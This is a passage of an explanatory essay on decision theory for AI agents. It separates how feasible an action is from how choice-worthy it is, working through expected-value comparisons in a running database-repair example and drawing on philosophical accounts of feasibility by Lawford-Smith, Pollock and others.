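# Feasibility and choice-worthiness: how AI systems should rank actions when success is uncertain and probability estimates are unreliable

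## What is the difference between a feasible action and a choice-worthy one?

An action is feasible to the degree that the agent is likely to succeed at what it attempts. It is choice-worthy to the degree that it is a good action to choose, given the probabilities, values, costs and risks of its possible outcomes, including failure. The two measures often rank actions in the same order, but the rankings can differ when failure is harmful. An AI system that changes files or moves money can do a lot of damage if it fails.

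Suppose an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out commands by itself, has to repair a damaged database in which some records are still readable. It has two methods and one attempt. With action A, it repairs the database in place, writing over the original files. This works 90% of the time. Success is worth 100 points, but failure destroys the surviving records, a loss of 500. With action B, it repairs a copy. The copy lacks some of what the live system has, so the repair works only 50% of the time. Success is again worth 100, because the agent can replace the original with the repaired copy. If the repair fails, the agent deletes the copy and nothing is lost.

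| Action | Chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair in place | 90% | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| B: repair a copy | 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Leave the database alone | – | – | – | 0 |

A is much more feasible than B, but B is a slightly better choice because its expected value is higher. A's expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 points, and B's is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Over a hundred such databases, A would on average repair ninety and wreck ten, while B would repair fifty and leave fifty as they were. Anyone who scored the agent only on the share of its repairs that worked would put A far ahead.

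### Probability, value and risk

A probability can be either an objective chance or someone's degree of belief. In the example, 90% is A's true success rate, but a real agent would have only its own estimate of that rate. Scalar feasibility comes in degrees and is the probability that the agent will bring about an outcome *if it tries*. In the binary sense, an outcome is feasible if the agent can bring it about at all. Both repairs are feasible in this sense, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

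Utility, or simply value, is a number for how good an outcome is, with higher numbers for outcomes that the chooser prefers or ought to prefer. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and the sum is the expected value of the action:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this sum "expected utility" and describes maximizing it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though one with several serious rivals.

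The zero on the scale is the null action, which means doing none of the alternatives and, here, leaving the database damaged. Moving the zero doesn't change the ranking. If we add 1,000 to every value, A comes to 1,040 and B to 1,050, so B is still ahead. But the consequences of the null action can change the ranking. Suppose the disk is failing, and the surviving records will be gone by morning unless the agent gets the database working tonight. A is still worth 40 on the old scale. But if B fails, the records are now lost too, an outcome valued at −500, so B drops to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200, and A becomes the better choice.

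An action is risk-free if, whether it succeeds or fails, it leaves the agent and others no worse off than the null action would. B meets this condition when the disk is sound. A also meets it when the disk is failing, because a botched repair would then destroy only data that would have been lost anyway. Few real actions are strictly risk-free. Copying a database could fill up a disk or put personal data where it shouldn't be, but the example assumes that it does neither.

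The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five widely used senses of "risk", and all five apply to A: the unwanted event (losing the surviving records), its cause (writing over the original), its probability (10%), its probability times its severity (0.1 × 500, or 50 points), and the fact that the chooser knows the probabilities. Expected value calculations use the product of probability and severity. A's expected value of 40 is an expected gain of 90 minus an expected loss of 50.

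In the sense that concerns known probabilities, decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" when the probabilities are available and one "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is also called ambiguity. Strictly, according to the same encyclopedia entry, only textbook cases with fair dice and coins count as decisions under risk, and treating any other probability as known is a simplification. This simplification does little harm for a machine part with a long record of use, but more for a new type of part whose failure rate experts have to guess. An agent that has never seen this database is closer to the case of the new part.

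The two repairs match a distinction engineers make between inherent safety and secondary prevention. Inherent safety removes a hazard, as when a factory replaces a flammable material with one that does not burn. Secondary prevention leaves the hazard in place but makes an accident less likely, for instance by keeping sparks away. Working on a copy removes the hazard to the original. Extra checks before the agent overwrites the original might raise A's 90% to 95%, but any error the checks missed could still damage the records.

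On the standard view, the higher an option's expected value, the more choice-worthy it is. Philosophers of moral uncertainty also use "choice-worthiness" for an option's rank under a particular moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines it as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option, according to that theory.

*Expected comparative utility theory* (Robert, 2024) proposes an alternative to the standard view. It scores an option in each possible state of the world by how far it exceeds or falls short of the best alternative in that state, then takes the probability-weighted sum. If the two repairs are the only options, this formula ranks them as expected value does, with B scoring 10 and A −10. Now suppose the agent can also leave the database alone, and that the success of one repair is independent of the success of the other. A still scores −10,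 but B falls to −40, so A now ranks higher. B no longer gets credit for avoiding A's disaster, because doing nothing would also have avoided it, but B still loses points in the 45% of cases where A would have worked and B does not. It seems odd that an option nobody would take should change the ranking of the other two. Expected value ranks two options the same way whatever else is available, which is a fair reason to keep to it here, although Robert argues for his theory on conceptual grounds and not from examples of this sort.

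### Feasibility, desirability and risk

In *Understanding Political Feasibility* (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2013), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith drew the distinction for politics. She asks what people are objecting to when they call a proposal such as nuclear disarmament infeasible. She holds that feasibility is independent of both desirability and risk, and that we consider all three when making a decision, weighing the probabilities of outcomes against their desirability and against the risks of the actions meant to produce them.

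In the database example, A's expected value can change while its chance of success stays at 90%, so information about that chance would not reveal the change. If a working database is worth 1,000 instead of 100, A's expected value rises to 850, ahead of B's 500. If only the loss on failure changes, from 500 to 5,000, A's expected value falls to −410.

Lawford-Smith argues that an outcome can be feasible without being choice-worthy, because it may take too much money or effort. She imagines a vineyard whose grapes must be picked before they go bad, where the nearest people able to pick them are several countries away. The harvest is strictly speaking feasible, since somebody could fly the pickers in, as people do with neurosurgeons, but the grapes may not be worth the airfares. In another example, a man could stage his wife's favourite opera in a desperate attempt to save their marriage, though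 it would take all his time and money. The difficulty does not make the attempt less feasible, because feasibility concerns what happens if he chooses it, but it does bear on whether he should. An unlikely outcome can also be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

The most choice-worthy action may have no chance of achieving the best outcome. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes a doctor whose patient has one of two equally likely conditions. One drug would completely cure the first condition but kill a patient with the second, and another would do the reverse. A third drug would almost cure him whichever condition he has. It has no chance of curing him completely, while each of the others has an even chance. The doctor should still give him the third drug, and MacAskill and Ord think any other choice would be reckless. A claim about feasibility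 is therefore incomplete until it names the outcome, because the third drug is certain to succeed if the goal is for the patient to survive in nearly full health.

They add that the patient in fact has a condition that one of the dangerous drugs would have cured. In one sense, that drug is what the doctor ought to give, but she cannot know this, so advice that depends on it is no use to her. Likewise, an agent that repairs its database in place will end up with a working database nine times out of ten, but that is not evidence that it chose well.

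People often lack the time to work through every possible outcome, so Lawford-Smith allows a shortcut. They can ask how feasible an outcome is and roughly how good it would be, then look for the best trade-off between the two. She calls this a heuristic and warns that it will sometimes give the wrong answer because it leaves risks out. Her doctoral thesis, *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (2010), gives an example in which one action has an 80% chance of bringing about its intended outcome and another has a 70% chance. The shortcut favours the first action. But that action's remaining 20% might be a risk of catastrophe, while the second action's remaining 30% might be a chance of something much better than the intended outcome. She attaches no values to these outcomes, but if either intended outcome is worth 100, the catastrophe −1,000 and the better outcome 200, the expected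 values are −120 for the first action and 130 for the second. The shortcut also fails in the database example because it ignores what happens if the action doesn't succeed. Success is worth 100 either way, so the agent picks the action with a 90% chance of success over the one with a 50% chance, and writes over the original.

Lawford-Smith offers two replies. The first is that thinking about the chance of serious harm is part of judging how desirable it is to pursue an outcome. Perhaps so, but then the shortcut no longer saves much work, since an agent that has weighed the harm of a failed repair by its probability has already done the expected-value sum. Her second reply is that all heuristics go wrong sometimes, and that we may use this one if it is right in most cases. That seems too lenient when a few errors can outweigh many gains. A rule that gains 10 points on each of ninety-nine databases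 and loses 5,000 on the hundredth is right 99% of the time but ends up 4,010 points down. A better test, from the later article, is that the heuristic's convenience must outweigh the harm from its errors.

In the thesis, Lawford-Smith also asks whether the desired state of affairs would be better than the status quo and what risks lie on each path towards it. Lawford-Smith writes that we should be reluctant to choose an action with a fifty per cent chance of success and a fifty per cent chance of catastrophe, unless our circumstances are so unstable that they make it choice-worthy. The failing disk is a small example of that exception.

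### Calibration and discrimination

The calculations above treated the 90% and the 50% as given. In practice, an agent has to estimate these probabilities, and its estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the agent gives each of a hundred repairs an 80% chance of working and eighty of them work, it is well calibrated on those repairs. If only fifty-five work, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

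Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, whether or not the exact numbers are right. Suppose an agent gives each of a hundred simple repairs a 95% chance of success and each of a hundred complicated ones an 85% chance. If seventy of the simple repairs and forty of the complicated ones work, the agent ranked the two kinds correctly, but both of its estimates were much too high. An agent that gave all two hundred repairs a 55% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since 110 of them work, but its estimates wouldn't help it choose which repairs to attempt.

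The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver-operator characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly picked success had a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The agent that states 55% every time scores 0.5. The overconfident agent scores only about 0.65 because it cannot tell one simple repair from another.

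Language models can also give inaccurate probabilities and still partly distinguish likely successes from likely failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of a set of programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that when models predicted facts about individual cases, their probabilities were typically poorly calibrated, and often consistently too high or too low within a given domain. In many tasks, however, the models were more accurate when their probabilities were more extreme, so the probabilities were still somewhat useful for deciding when a model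 should abstain from acting on its prediction.

An agent can identify the more feasible of two actions by correctly ranking their chances of success. If it rates repairing the database in place (A) as likelier to work than repairing a copy (B), it has the right answer even if both of its percentages are wrong. Choice-worthiness depends on the percentages themselves. If A's true success rate were 80% instead of 90%, A would still be more feasible than B, but its expected value would be 80 − 100 = −20, and the agent would do better to leave the database alone.

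## What makes one action more feasible than another, and how does that enter its worth?

The chances in the database example, 90% for repairing in place (A) and 50% for repairing a copy (B), apply if the agent attempts the repair. The leading accounts of feasibility include the same condition, but philosophers disagree about what counts as an attempt and about whether a low chance of success should rule an action out. How the chance of success should enter an action's expected value is a separate question, but the two should not be multiplied together.

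### Binary and scalar feasibility

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith proposed tests for two senses of "feasible". In the binary sense, an outcome is feasible for an agent only if no hard constraint makes it impossible for the agent to bring it about. In the scalar sense, one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable given that the agent tries to bring it about. This probability depends on soft constraints, which make success less likely but not impossible.

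In her later article, Lawford-Smith wrote both tests as conditional probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if some available action A gives it a probability above zero:

P(O | A) > 0 for at least one available action A

Its scalar feasibility is its probability given the best available action:

SF(O) = the highest value of P(O | A) among the available actions

"Best" here means most likely to produce the outcome. How feasible it is for someone to break a window depends on what happens if she throws a brick at it, not if she stares at it. Repairing in place is the most likely way to get a working database, so the feasibility of getting one is 90%, even though repairing a copy has the higher expected value. The 90% figure applies only if the agent is willing to use the dangerous method. If it may use only risk-free methods, the figure is 50%.

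Some hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, bind everyone at all times. Lawford-Smith also counts as hard some constraints that hold only for a while or for one agent. A builder cannot spend more than he could beg or borrow, and someone who speaks only one language cannot give a speech in another this afternoon, though she could enrol in a class. Similarly, an AI agent cannot write to the disk until somebody gives it permission. In politics, soft constraints include the economic system, existing institutions and the culture. For an AI agent, they might include a slow network or poor documentation, which would make a repair less likely to work but would not prevent it.

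Lawford-Smith keeps the binary test weak because she doesn't want to dismiss a very good outcome unless we are fairly sure that nobody can achieve it, so almost everything passes. A single worker will not pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they rot, but unless we put the probability at exactly zero, the test counts the harvest as feasible for her, just as it does for a union of fruit pickers. The scalar test distinguishes the worker's case from the union's. In a doctoral thesis on feasibility, Daniel Guillery argues against other philosophers' binary definitions.

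Feasibility is also different from ease. Lawford-Smith points out that it is very easy to put all one's money on black at a casino, but the chance of doubling the money is slightly less than half.

### Why the probability assumes an attempt

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and it would be neither hard nor expensive. If feasibility were the probability that something will happen, his going would be infeasible, which is absurd because he would very probably get there if he tried.

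The same correction applies to an agent's record. Suppose an agent faces a hundred damaged databases, tries to repair ten of them by working on a copy, and succeeds with five. The method repaired 5% of all the databases, but 50% of those the agent tried it on. Even the 50% could mislead if the agent picked the ten easiest cases, because we want to know what would happen if it tried the method on the next database. If conditional probabilities turn out to cause trouble, Lawford-Smith suggests replacing them with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent acted.

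Lawford-Smith's main reason for assuming that the person tries is a moral one. Being unwilling to do something does not release a person from an obligation to do it, so it shouldn't make the action less feasible for that person. Other people's unwillingness does count, because it is part of the situation in which the person acts. Her example is emigration from North Korea. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift the restrictions on leaving the country, but it is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because he won't lift those restrictions any time soon. Likewise, if the database agent needs an administrator's approval to make a copy, its estimate should include the chance that the administrator refuses, but not its own reluctance to make the copy.

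We get strange results if we assume that everybody tries. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, asks us to imagine everyone on Earth who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. If they all tried, they would probably succeed, so this would count as more feasible than a football team carrying out a plan to score a goal. Lawford-Smith avoids this result by assuming that only the agent in question tries. That agent can be a group, but only if the group has some way of making decisions and coordinating its members, which the world's population does not.

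### Should there be a minimum chance of success?

Brennan and Southwood define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success, conditional on trying. They want a notion that limits what people ought to do, and mere possibility seems too weak for that. A person with no medical training could perform a delicate brain operation, in the sense that no law of nature forbids it, but they would not say that he ought to. Stemplowska also prefers a threshold, which she provisionally sets at 50%, leaving open whether it should be higher or lower.

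Suppose someone is trapped on an upper floor of a burning building. She will certainly die if she stays, and she has a 10% chance of surviving if she jumps. With a threshold of 50%, it is not feasible for her to save herself by jumping, so if people ought to do only what is feasible, it is not true that she ought to save herself that way. But clearly she should jump. A defender of the threshold can answer that surviving is not feasible but jumping is, since she would almost certainly manage to jump if she tried, and so jumping may well be what she ought to do.

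This answer works if there is only one window. Suppose there is another, from which she would have a 30% chance of surviving. Both jumps are feasible and survival is infeasible either way, so the threshold doesn't help her choose. The scalar measure does, because 30% is more than 10%. Since failure means death in both cases, the jump she is more likely to survive is also more choice-worthy.

A threshold can also remove the best option. If the database agent discarded every method with less than a 60% chance of success before comparing their values, it would drop the copy and be left with the repair in place, losing 10 points of expected value. We also don't need a threshold to rule out the untrained surgeon's attempt. Its expected value is already very low because his chance of success is tiny and he would probably do great harm.

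In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood later gave feasibility a different role. He holds that it determines which actions are worth deliberating about, but has no further bearing on which of them to choose. Someone recovering from a surfing accident might count her enjoyment as a reason to take up surfing again and the danger as a reason not to, but it would be odd for her to list the fact that surfing is feasible as another reason. That is true if feasibility is a yes-or-no matter. But if she had to choose between two beaches and was more likely to manage the waves at one of them, she could reasonably count that in its favor. Even if we follow Southwood and call this a probability instead of a degree of feasibility, she would still have to take it into account.

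### Agents that cannot try

Assuming that an agent tries makes sense only if she is able to try. Stemplowska denies that people always can, and gives the example of an utterly exhausted person who at some point can no longer will herself to stay awake, whatever the reward. Lawford-Smith accepts that very strong phobias and addictions can make an action less feasible for the person who has them. Such cases are hard to tell from mere unwillingness.

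The political philosopher David Wiens would treat an action as infeasible if repeated efforts in good faith have failed. Stemplowska doubts that we can identify good faith, because the agent may deceive herself about how hard she tried, and anyone judging by her conduct can always ask whether she would have succeeded had she really wanted to. Stemplowska instead asks whether any conceivable incentive would get the agent to try and make her likely to succeed. If so, the agent is merely unwilling. Refusals on principle are an exception to this test. Perhaps no reward could make someone commit murder, but if that is only because she thinks it wrong, Stemplowska still counts murder as feasible for her.

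Stemplowska allows the incentives to be wildly unrealistic, even immortality. Someone who could bring herself to approach a spider only for the sake of her child's happiness is therefore also able to approach one on an ordinary evening, but doesn't think it worth the distress. This seems right as an account of ability, but it is a poor guide to what she will do. Lawford-Smith warns that relying on people to do whatever is feasible for them would be foolish.

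Feasibility also depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) discusses trying to run 100 metres in a given time. This could mean running as fast as one can on the day, or it could include years of dedicated training. The probability of success given an attempt may be very different in the two cases. Similarly, the database agent's 50% chance of success with a copy might apply to an hour's work but not to a whole night's. An estimate of feasibility should therefore state the time and resources that the attempt may use.

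Training for the sprint would also leave less time for everything else. Hamlin calls actions "co-feasible" if an agent can do all of them, and notes that actions may be feasible individually but not together. With a single attempt, the database agent can repair in place or repair a copy, but not both. As Hamlin describes it, Wiens builds his account of feasibility around this kind of limit. Economists draw a "production possibility frontier" to show which combinations of goods a society could produce with its resources and technology. Wiens extends the idea to constraints of every kind, including people's motivation, and counts a state of affairs as feasible if it lies within the resulting limits. On this view, we would ask which complete results the agent's time, storage and permissions allow, instead of how likely one repair is to work. This helps rule out impossible plans, but the agent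 still needs probabilities to choose among the rest.

### Value feasibility

The accounts so far keep feasibility separate from how good an outcome is. Hamlin argues that the two overlap because some questions about feasibility concern values, such as whether a society could be fully equal and still leave people enough freedom. If equality and freedom conflict, he calls their combination infeasible. A shortage of resources can also make the combination infeasible, even when the values themselves are compatible. In other cases, values exclude an outcome directly. For example, a farm might be able to produce a certain amount of meat, but not while treating its animals properly.

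By this reasoning, a rule against overwriting the only surviving records would make the repair in place infeasible in terms of value. The feasibility of a working database would fall from 90% to 50%, although neither method had become less likely to work. People do talk this way, as when an engineer says a procedure is "not possible" because the safety rules forbid it. But a planner that recorded only the 50% would lose information it might need. If the disk began to fail and the records were about to be lost anyway, the reason for the rule would be gone, and the planner would need to know that the repair in place works 90% of the time.

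We can also count the same harm twice. If we lower the feasibility of repairing in place because failure would destroy the records, and then subtract that loss again when we calculate expected value, the action will look worse than it is. It is safer to record prohibitions separately, as limits on what the agent may do, without changing the probability of success.

### Why we cannot just multiply value by the chance of success

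The usual formula for expected value weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the action. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argued that this gives bad advice about ordinary actions because it assumes the agent can perform whatever it chooses. He imagines choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. He would enjoy the film more, but he can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance the drivers are on strike. Suppose the film is worth 10 points and the book 6. The formula averages only over cases where he gets to the film, and in all of those there is no strike, so the film scores 10 however likely the strike is.

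In the database example, we would make the same mistake if we defined each action as successfully repairing the database. Performing either action would then guarantee a working database, so both would score 100. The earlier figures of 40 and 50 were right because we treated each repair as an attempt that could fail.

Pollock points out that an attempt can take effort or cause harm even if it fails. Someone who fails to move a boulder with a pry bar has still used up a lot of energy and may have pulled a muscle. This is why Pollock objects to multiplying an action's ordinary expected value by the chance of succeeding if one tries. Say that moving the boulder is worth 100 points, the effort subtracts 30, and half of all attempts succeed. An attempt is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. Multiplying the net value of success by the chance of success gives 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 35, which is too high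 because it counts the effort only when the boulder moves. For the repairs, this shortcut gives 90 for working in place and 50 for working on a copy, and it leaves out the destroyed records altogether.

The remedy is to use the expected value of *trying* to perform the action, written EV(try A), which accounts for both success and failure. In Pollock's example, you are offered $10 for wiggling one finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling another that is paralysed now but may have recovered by then. If the healthy finger is certain to move, trying to wiggle the paralysed one has the higher expected value when its chance of moving exceeds 10%.

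But an agent may be unable even to try. Pollock imagines showing you a wooden block, throwing it into an incinerator and then asking you to paint it red. Nothing you did would count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. The same would be true if he had only tricked you into believing it. If the block had burned but you believed it was sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you could try to paint it by switching them on. An agent may also lack a plan, materials or information when the time comes. Since a decision always comes before the action, Pollock concludes that nobody can be certain of being able to try.

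The chance that you will be able to try an action must affect the choice too. In a war game, a plan to attack with an aeroplane is worth less if the enemy may destroy the aeroplane first. Pollock shows that multiplying EV(try A) by the probability of being able to try A doesn't work either. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Action C adds $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Action D adds $1, and you can certainly try it. Either action is sure to succeed if you try it.

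| Action | Chance of being able to try | Total if tried | Total × chance | Extra gain | Extra gain × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | $20 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| D | 100% | $11 | $11 | $1 | $1 |

C is plainly better. Someone who chooses it has an even chance of getting $20 or $10, for an average of $15, compared with $11 for D. Discounting the totals puts D ahead because it ignores the guaranteed $10 that the person still gets when C is unavailable. Discounting only the gains above the guaranteed $10 gives $5 for C and $1 for D, which ranks them correctly.

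We have to measure each action's gains relative to the null action before we multiply by the chance of being able to try it. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change an ordinary expected-value ranking, but it can change the ranking if we multiply totals by that chance. The score of an action with a 50% chance then rises by only half the added amount, while the score of an action that is sure to be available rises by all of it.

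### Pollock's formula and its meaning

Pollock also compares trying an action with what doing nothing would be worth *given that you could try*. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 note, and action A is to turn the note round once in your hand. This is pointless, but you can try it only if you have won, so EV(try A) is $20, while the unconditional expected value of doing nothing is close to zero. The difference of almost $20 is due entirely to the lottery. Multiplying it by the one-in-a-million chance that you can try makes the error tiny but still gives a pointless action a positive score. Given that you could try, doing nothing is also worth $20, so the difference disappears.

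The result is Pollock's formula for what he calls the expected utility of an action:

expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(null action, given that A can be tried)]

The bracketed term is the expected value the attempt adds when the agent is able to make it. EV(try A) already includes the chance that the attempt succeeds, so multiplying by that chance again would count it twice. If the agent has no chance of being able to try, Pollock sets the expected utility at zero.

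He admits that the formula looks ad hoc, and justifies it by showing that it measures the value of a *conditional policy*: try to do A if you can, and otherwise do nothing. Let *p* be the chance of being able to try. The policy is worth

*p* × EV(try A) + (1 − *p*) × EV(null action, given that A cannot be tried)

Simply doing nothing is worth

*p* × EV(null action, given that A can be tried) + (1 − *p*) × EV(null action, given that A cannot be tried)

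Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels the parts for the case where the agent cannot try, leaving Pollock's formula. He argues that choosing an action in advance amounts to adopting such a policy, since the most one can decide in advance is to try the action if one can. For action C in the table, the policy is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, which is 5 more than doing nothing.

The formula can change the agent's choice in the database example. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the disk has room for a copy, and the agent can always work in place. Repairing a copy now scores 0.7 × 50 = 35, so repairing in place is better, at 40. Repairing a copy is better only if the chance of enough room is above 80%.

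But the agent could also plan to use a copy if there is room and to repair in place if there is not. If the amount of free space doesn't affect the other figures, and finding out whether there is room doesn't use up an attempt, this plan is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47. That is higher than either method's score, and the plan starts with the method that the formula ranked lower. The problem is that Pollock's argument uses only policies that fall back on doing nothing, though he mentions policies with other fallbacks. An agent that can switch methods when one turns out to be unavailable should compare whole plans, including what it will do in that case.

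### Are an agent's options its decisions?

Unlike Pollock, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that an agent's options are the decisions it can make rather than the actions it decides on. He wants an account of what a rational agent ought to do that can guide the agent, support praise and blame, and predict what ideally rational agents will do. Such an account can guide an agent only if the agent is always in a position to know what its options are. An agent may be wrong about whether it can repair a database, or even whether it will be able to try, but it seems more likely to know which decisions it can make.

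Pollock had considered a similar proposal from the philosopher Henry Kyburg and rejected it. He wonders whether an addicted smoker can literally decide to stop. His main complaint is that decisions have consequences of their own, which seem irrelevant to the action. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife and make him feel guilty, while running might do neither, because she might come to find it exciting. People also fail to carry out their decisions. He may decide to go to the grocery store, then get distracted and never set off. This possibility lowers the expected value of deciding to go, but Pollock thinks it doesn't affect whether he should go.

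The grocery example is convincing partly because so little is at stake. Suppose that when the database agent decides to work on a copy, one time in ten it loses track of that decision and deletes the damaged files instead. Trying to repair a copy is still worth 50 points, but deciding to do so is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 500 = −5, which is worse than leaving the database alone. Anyone considering this agent for the job would want to know the second figure.

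But counting such lapses brings back the excuse that Lawford-Smith wanted to exclude by assuming that the agent tries. The lazy father could say that deciding to go to the hockey game is hardly worthwhile, since he knows he will stay in bed anyway. He still ought to go, even though he may be right about what he will do and his daughter would be wise not to wait for him.

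## When should a less feasible but risk-free action be preferred?

Pat needs $50 to bet on a horse. She could ask Chris to lend it to her, but Chris might refuse. She could also rob a convenience store. Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Planning for Contingencies*, stipulate that the robbery is certain to get her the money. That makes robbery the more feasible plan, but they still call it "a bad plan for other reasons".

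The paper doesn't list its reasons for preferring that Pat ask Chris for $50 rather than rob a shop, but the main one is presumably that a robbery hurts other people even if it succeeds. Repairing the database in place does harm only when it fails, so making it more reliable would make it safer. That wouldn't help with the robbery, which already works every time. Suppose having the $50 is worth 50 points to Pat, the robbery does 500 points of harm to the shop and its staff, and Chris would lend her the money 40% of the time. Then the robbery is worth 50 − 500 = −450, and asking Chris is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20. If Pat counted only the effects on herself, the robbery would come out ahead, 50 to 20.

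### Choosing between two actions

To compare a risky action with a risk-free one, let *p* be the risky action's chance of success, *G* the gain if it succeeds, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* any cost or harm that follows either way. We measure all of these from the null action. The risky action's expected value is

*p*G − (1 − *p*)L − *c*

A risk-free action that offers the same gain with probability *q* is worth *q*G. It is the better choice when *q*G is larger than the expression above. Dividing both sides by G gives

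*q* > *p* − [(1 − *p*)L + *c*] / G

The fraction is the risky action's expected harm divided by the gain, and the risk-free action can be less feasible by up to this amount and still be the better choice. For repairing in place, the expected harm is 0.1 × 500 = 50 points, or half the gain, so repairing a copy (B) can be up to 50 percentage points less likely to work. B is the better choice here because its 50% chance of working is above the break-even value of *q*, which is 0.4. For the robbery, the expected harm is ten times the gain, so the break-even value is 1 − 10 = −9. Every probability is above that, so Pat would do better to ask Chris even if Chris were certain to refuse.

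The break-even value rises quickly as the risky action becomes more reliable. If extra checks raise A's success rate from 90% to 95%, B's chance of success must exceed 70%, rather than 40%, for B to be the better choice. Each percentage point of reliability adds one point of expected gain and removes five points of expected loss, because a failure is five times as bad as a success is good. A becomes the better choice once its success rate exceeds about 92%. An agent with good enough checks and only one attempt should therefore work in place, even though working on a copy removes the hazard altogether.

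A larger gain also favours the risky action. If a working database is worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the expected harm of 50 is 5% of the gain, and B would need a success rate above 85% to be the better choice.

### Is the risky action worth attempting at all?

Sometimes there is no risk-free method, and the only alternative is to do nothing. If the risky action has no cost apart from the loss on failure, it is better than nothing when *p*G exceeds (1 − *p*)L, which means

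*p* > L / (G + L)

For A the threshold is 500/600, or about 83%. This means successes must outnumber failures by more than five to one, and A's 90% success rate gives nine to one. For B the threshold is zero, because failing at B loses nothing, so any chance of success makes it worth trying.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide how probable a disease must be before they give a treatment that could harm a healthy patient. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues credit Pauker and Kassirer with bringing this kind of threshold into clinical decision theory in 1980 (*Pandora's Regret*, 2026).

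The minimum chance of success that justifies acting depends on how the loss from failure compares with the gain from success, so no single minimum suits every decision. Stemplowska provisionally proposed 50% as the threshold for feasibility. That would be the right minimum for acting if the loss equalled the gain. If the loss were 99 times the gain, the minimum would be 99%.

When an action also has a cost or harm *c* that occurs whether or not it succeeds, the threshold rises to (L + *c*) / (G + L). For the robbery, this is 500/50, or 10. No probability can exceed 1, so an agent can't make such an action worth doing by getting better at it.

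An action that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another action may be better still, just as B is worth more than A even though A passes its threshold. If the database agent kept only the actions that passed their thresholds and then picked the most feasible one, it would overwrite the original files.

### When there is time for both

So far, the database agent has been allowed only one attempt. Suppose it now has time to try repairing the copy first and, if that fails, to repair the original in place. Suppose also that failing to repair the copy doesn't change the chance that repairing the original will work.

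| Plan | Chance of a working database | Chance of losing the records | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in place | 90% | 10% | 40 |
| Repair a copy | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Repair a copy, then in place if that fails | 95% | 5% | 70 |

Trying the copy is worth 50 points. It fails half the time, and the agent then tries the in-place repair, which is worth 40 and so adds 0.5 × 40 = 20. This combined plan is also the most likely to produce a working database, so the agent makes its goal more feasible by starting with the less feasible method. The opposite order doesn't have the same benefit, because a failed in-place repair destroys the records the agent would have copied.

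B needs a 40% chance of success only when trying it means giving up A. If both can be tried and B's chance of success is *q*, trying B first is worth 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 60*q*, points. That beats the 40 points for going straight to A whenever *q* is above zero. Even a 5% chance would add three points.

Pryor and Collins recommend the same kind of plan for Pat: ask Chris first, and rob the store only if he refuses. With the numbers above, this plan is worth 20 + 0.6 × (−450) = −250. That is better than robbing the store immediately, but much worse than asking Chris and going without the bet if he refuses. The agent should keep a fallback only if it will be better than doing nothing when it is needed, which is true of repairing in place but not of the robbery.

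The plan includes the robbery because their planner, Cassandra, looks for plans that reach the goal whatever happens. It would not normally produce one in which Pat sometimes fails to get the money. Pryor and Collins point out that even to prefer asking first, Cassandra would have to estimate the costs of actions and do "something akin to an expected value computation". They also consider allowing plans in which a goal fails, at a high fixed penalty, when the planner cannot reach it. But if that penalty were larger than the harm of the robbery, the planner would still choose the robbery.

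### Why a free attempt goes first

Suppose two attempts at the same goal both cost something. The agent will make the second only if the first fails, and the order doesn't affect the chance that one of them will work. It therefore only has to compare the expected costs. If attempt *i* goes first, the expected cost is

*c*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*c*ⱼ

and if attempt *j* goes first, it is

*c*ⱼ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)*c*ᵢ

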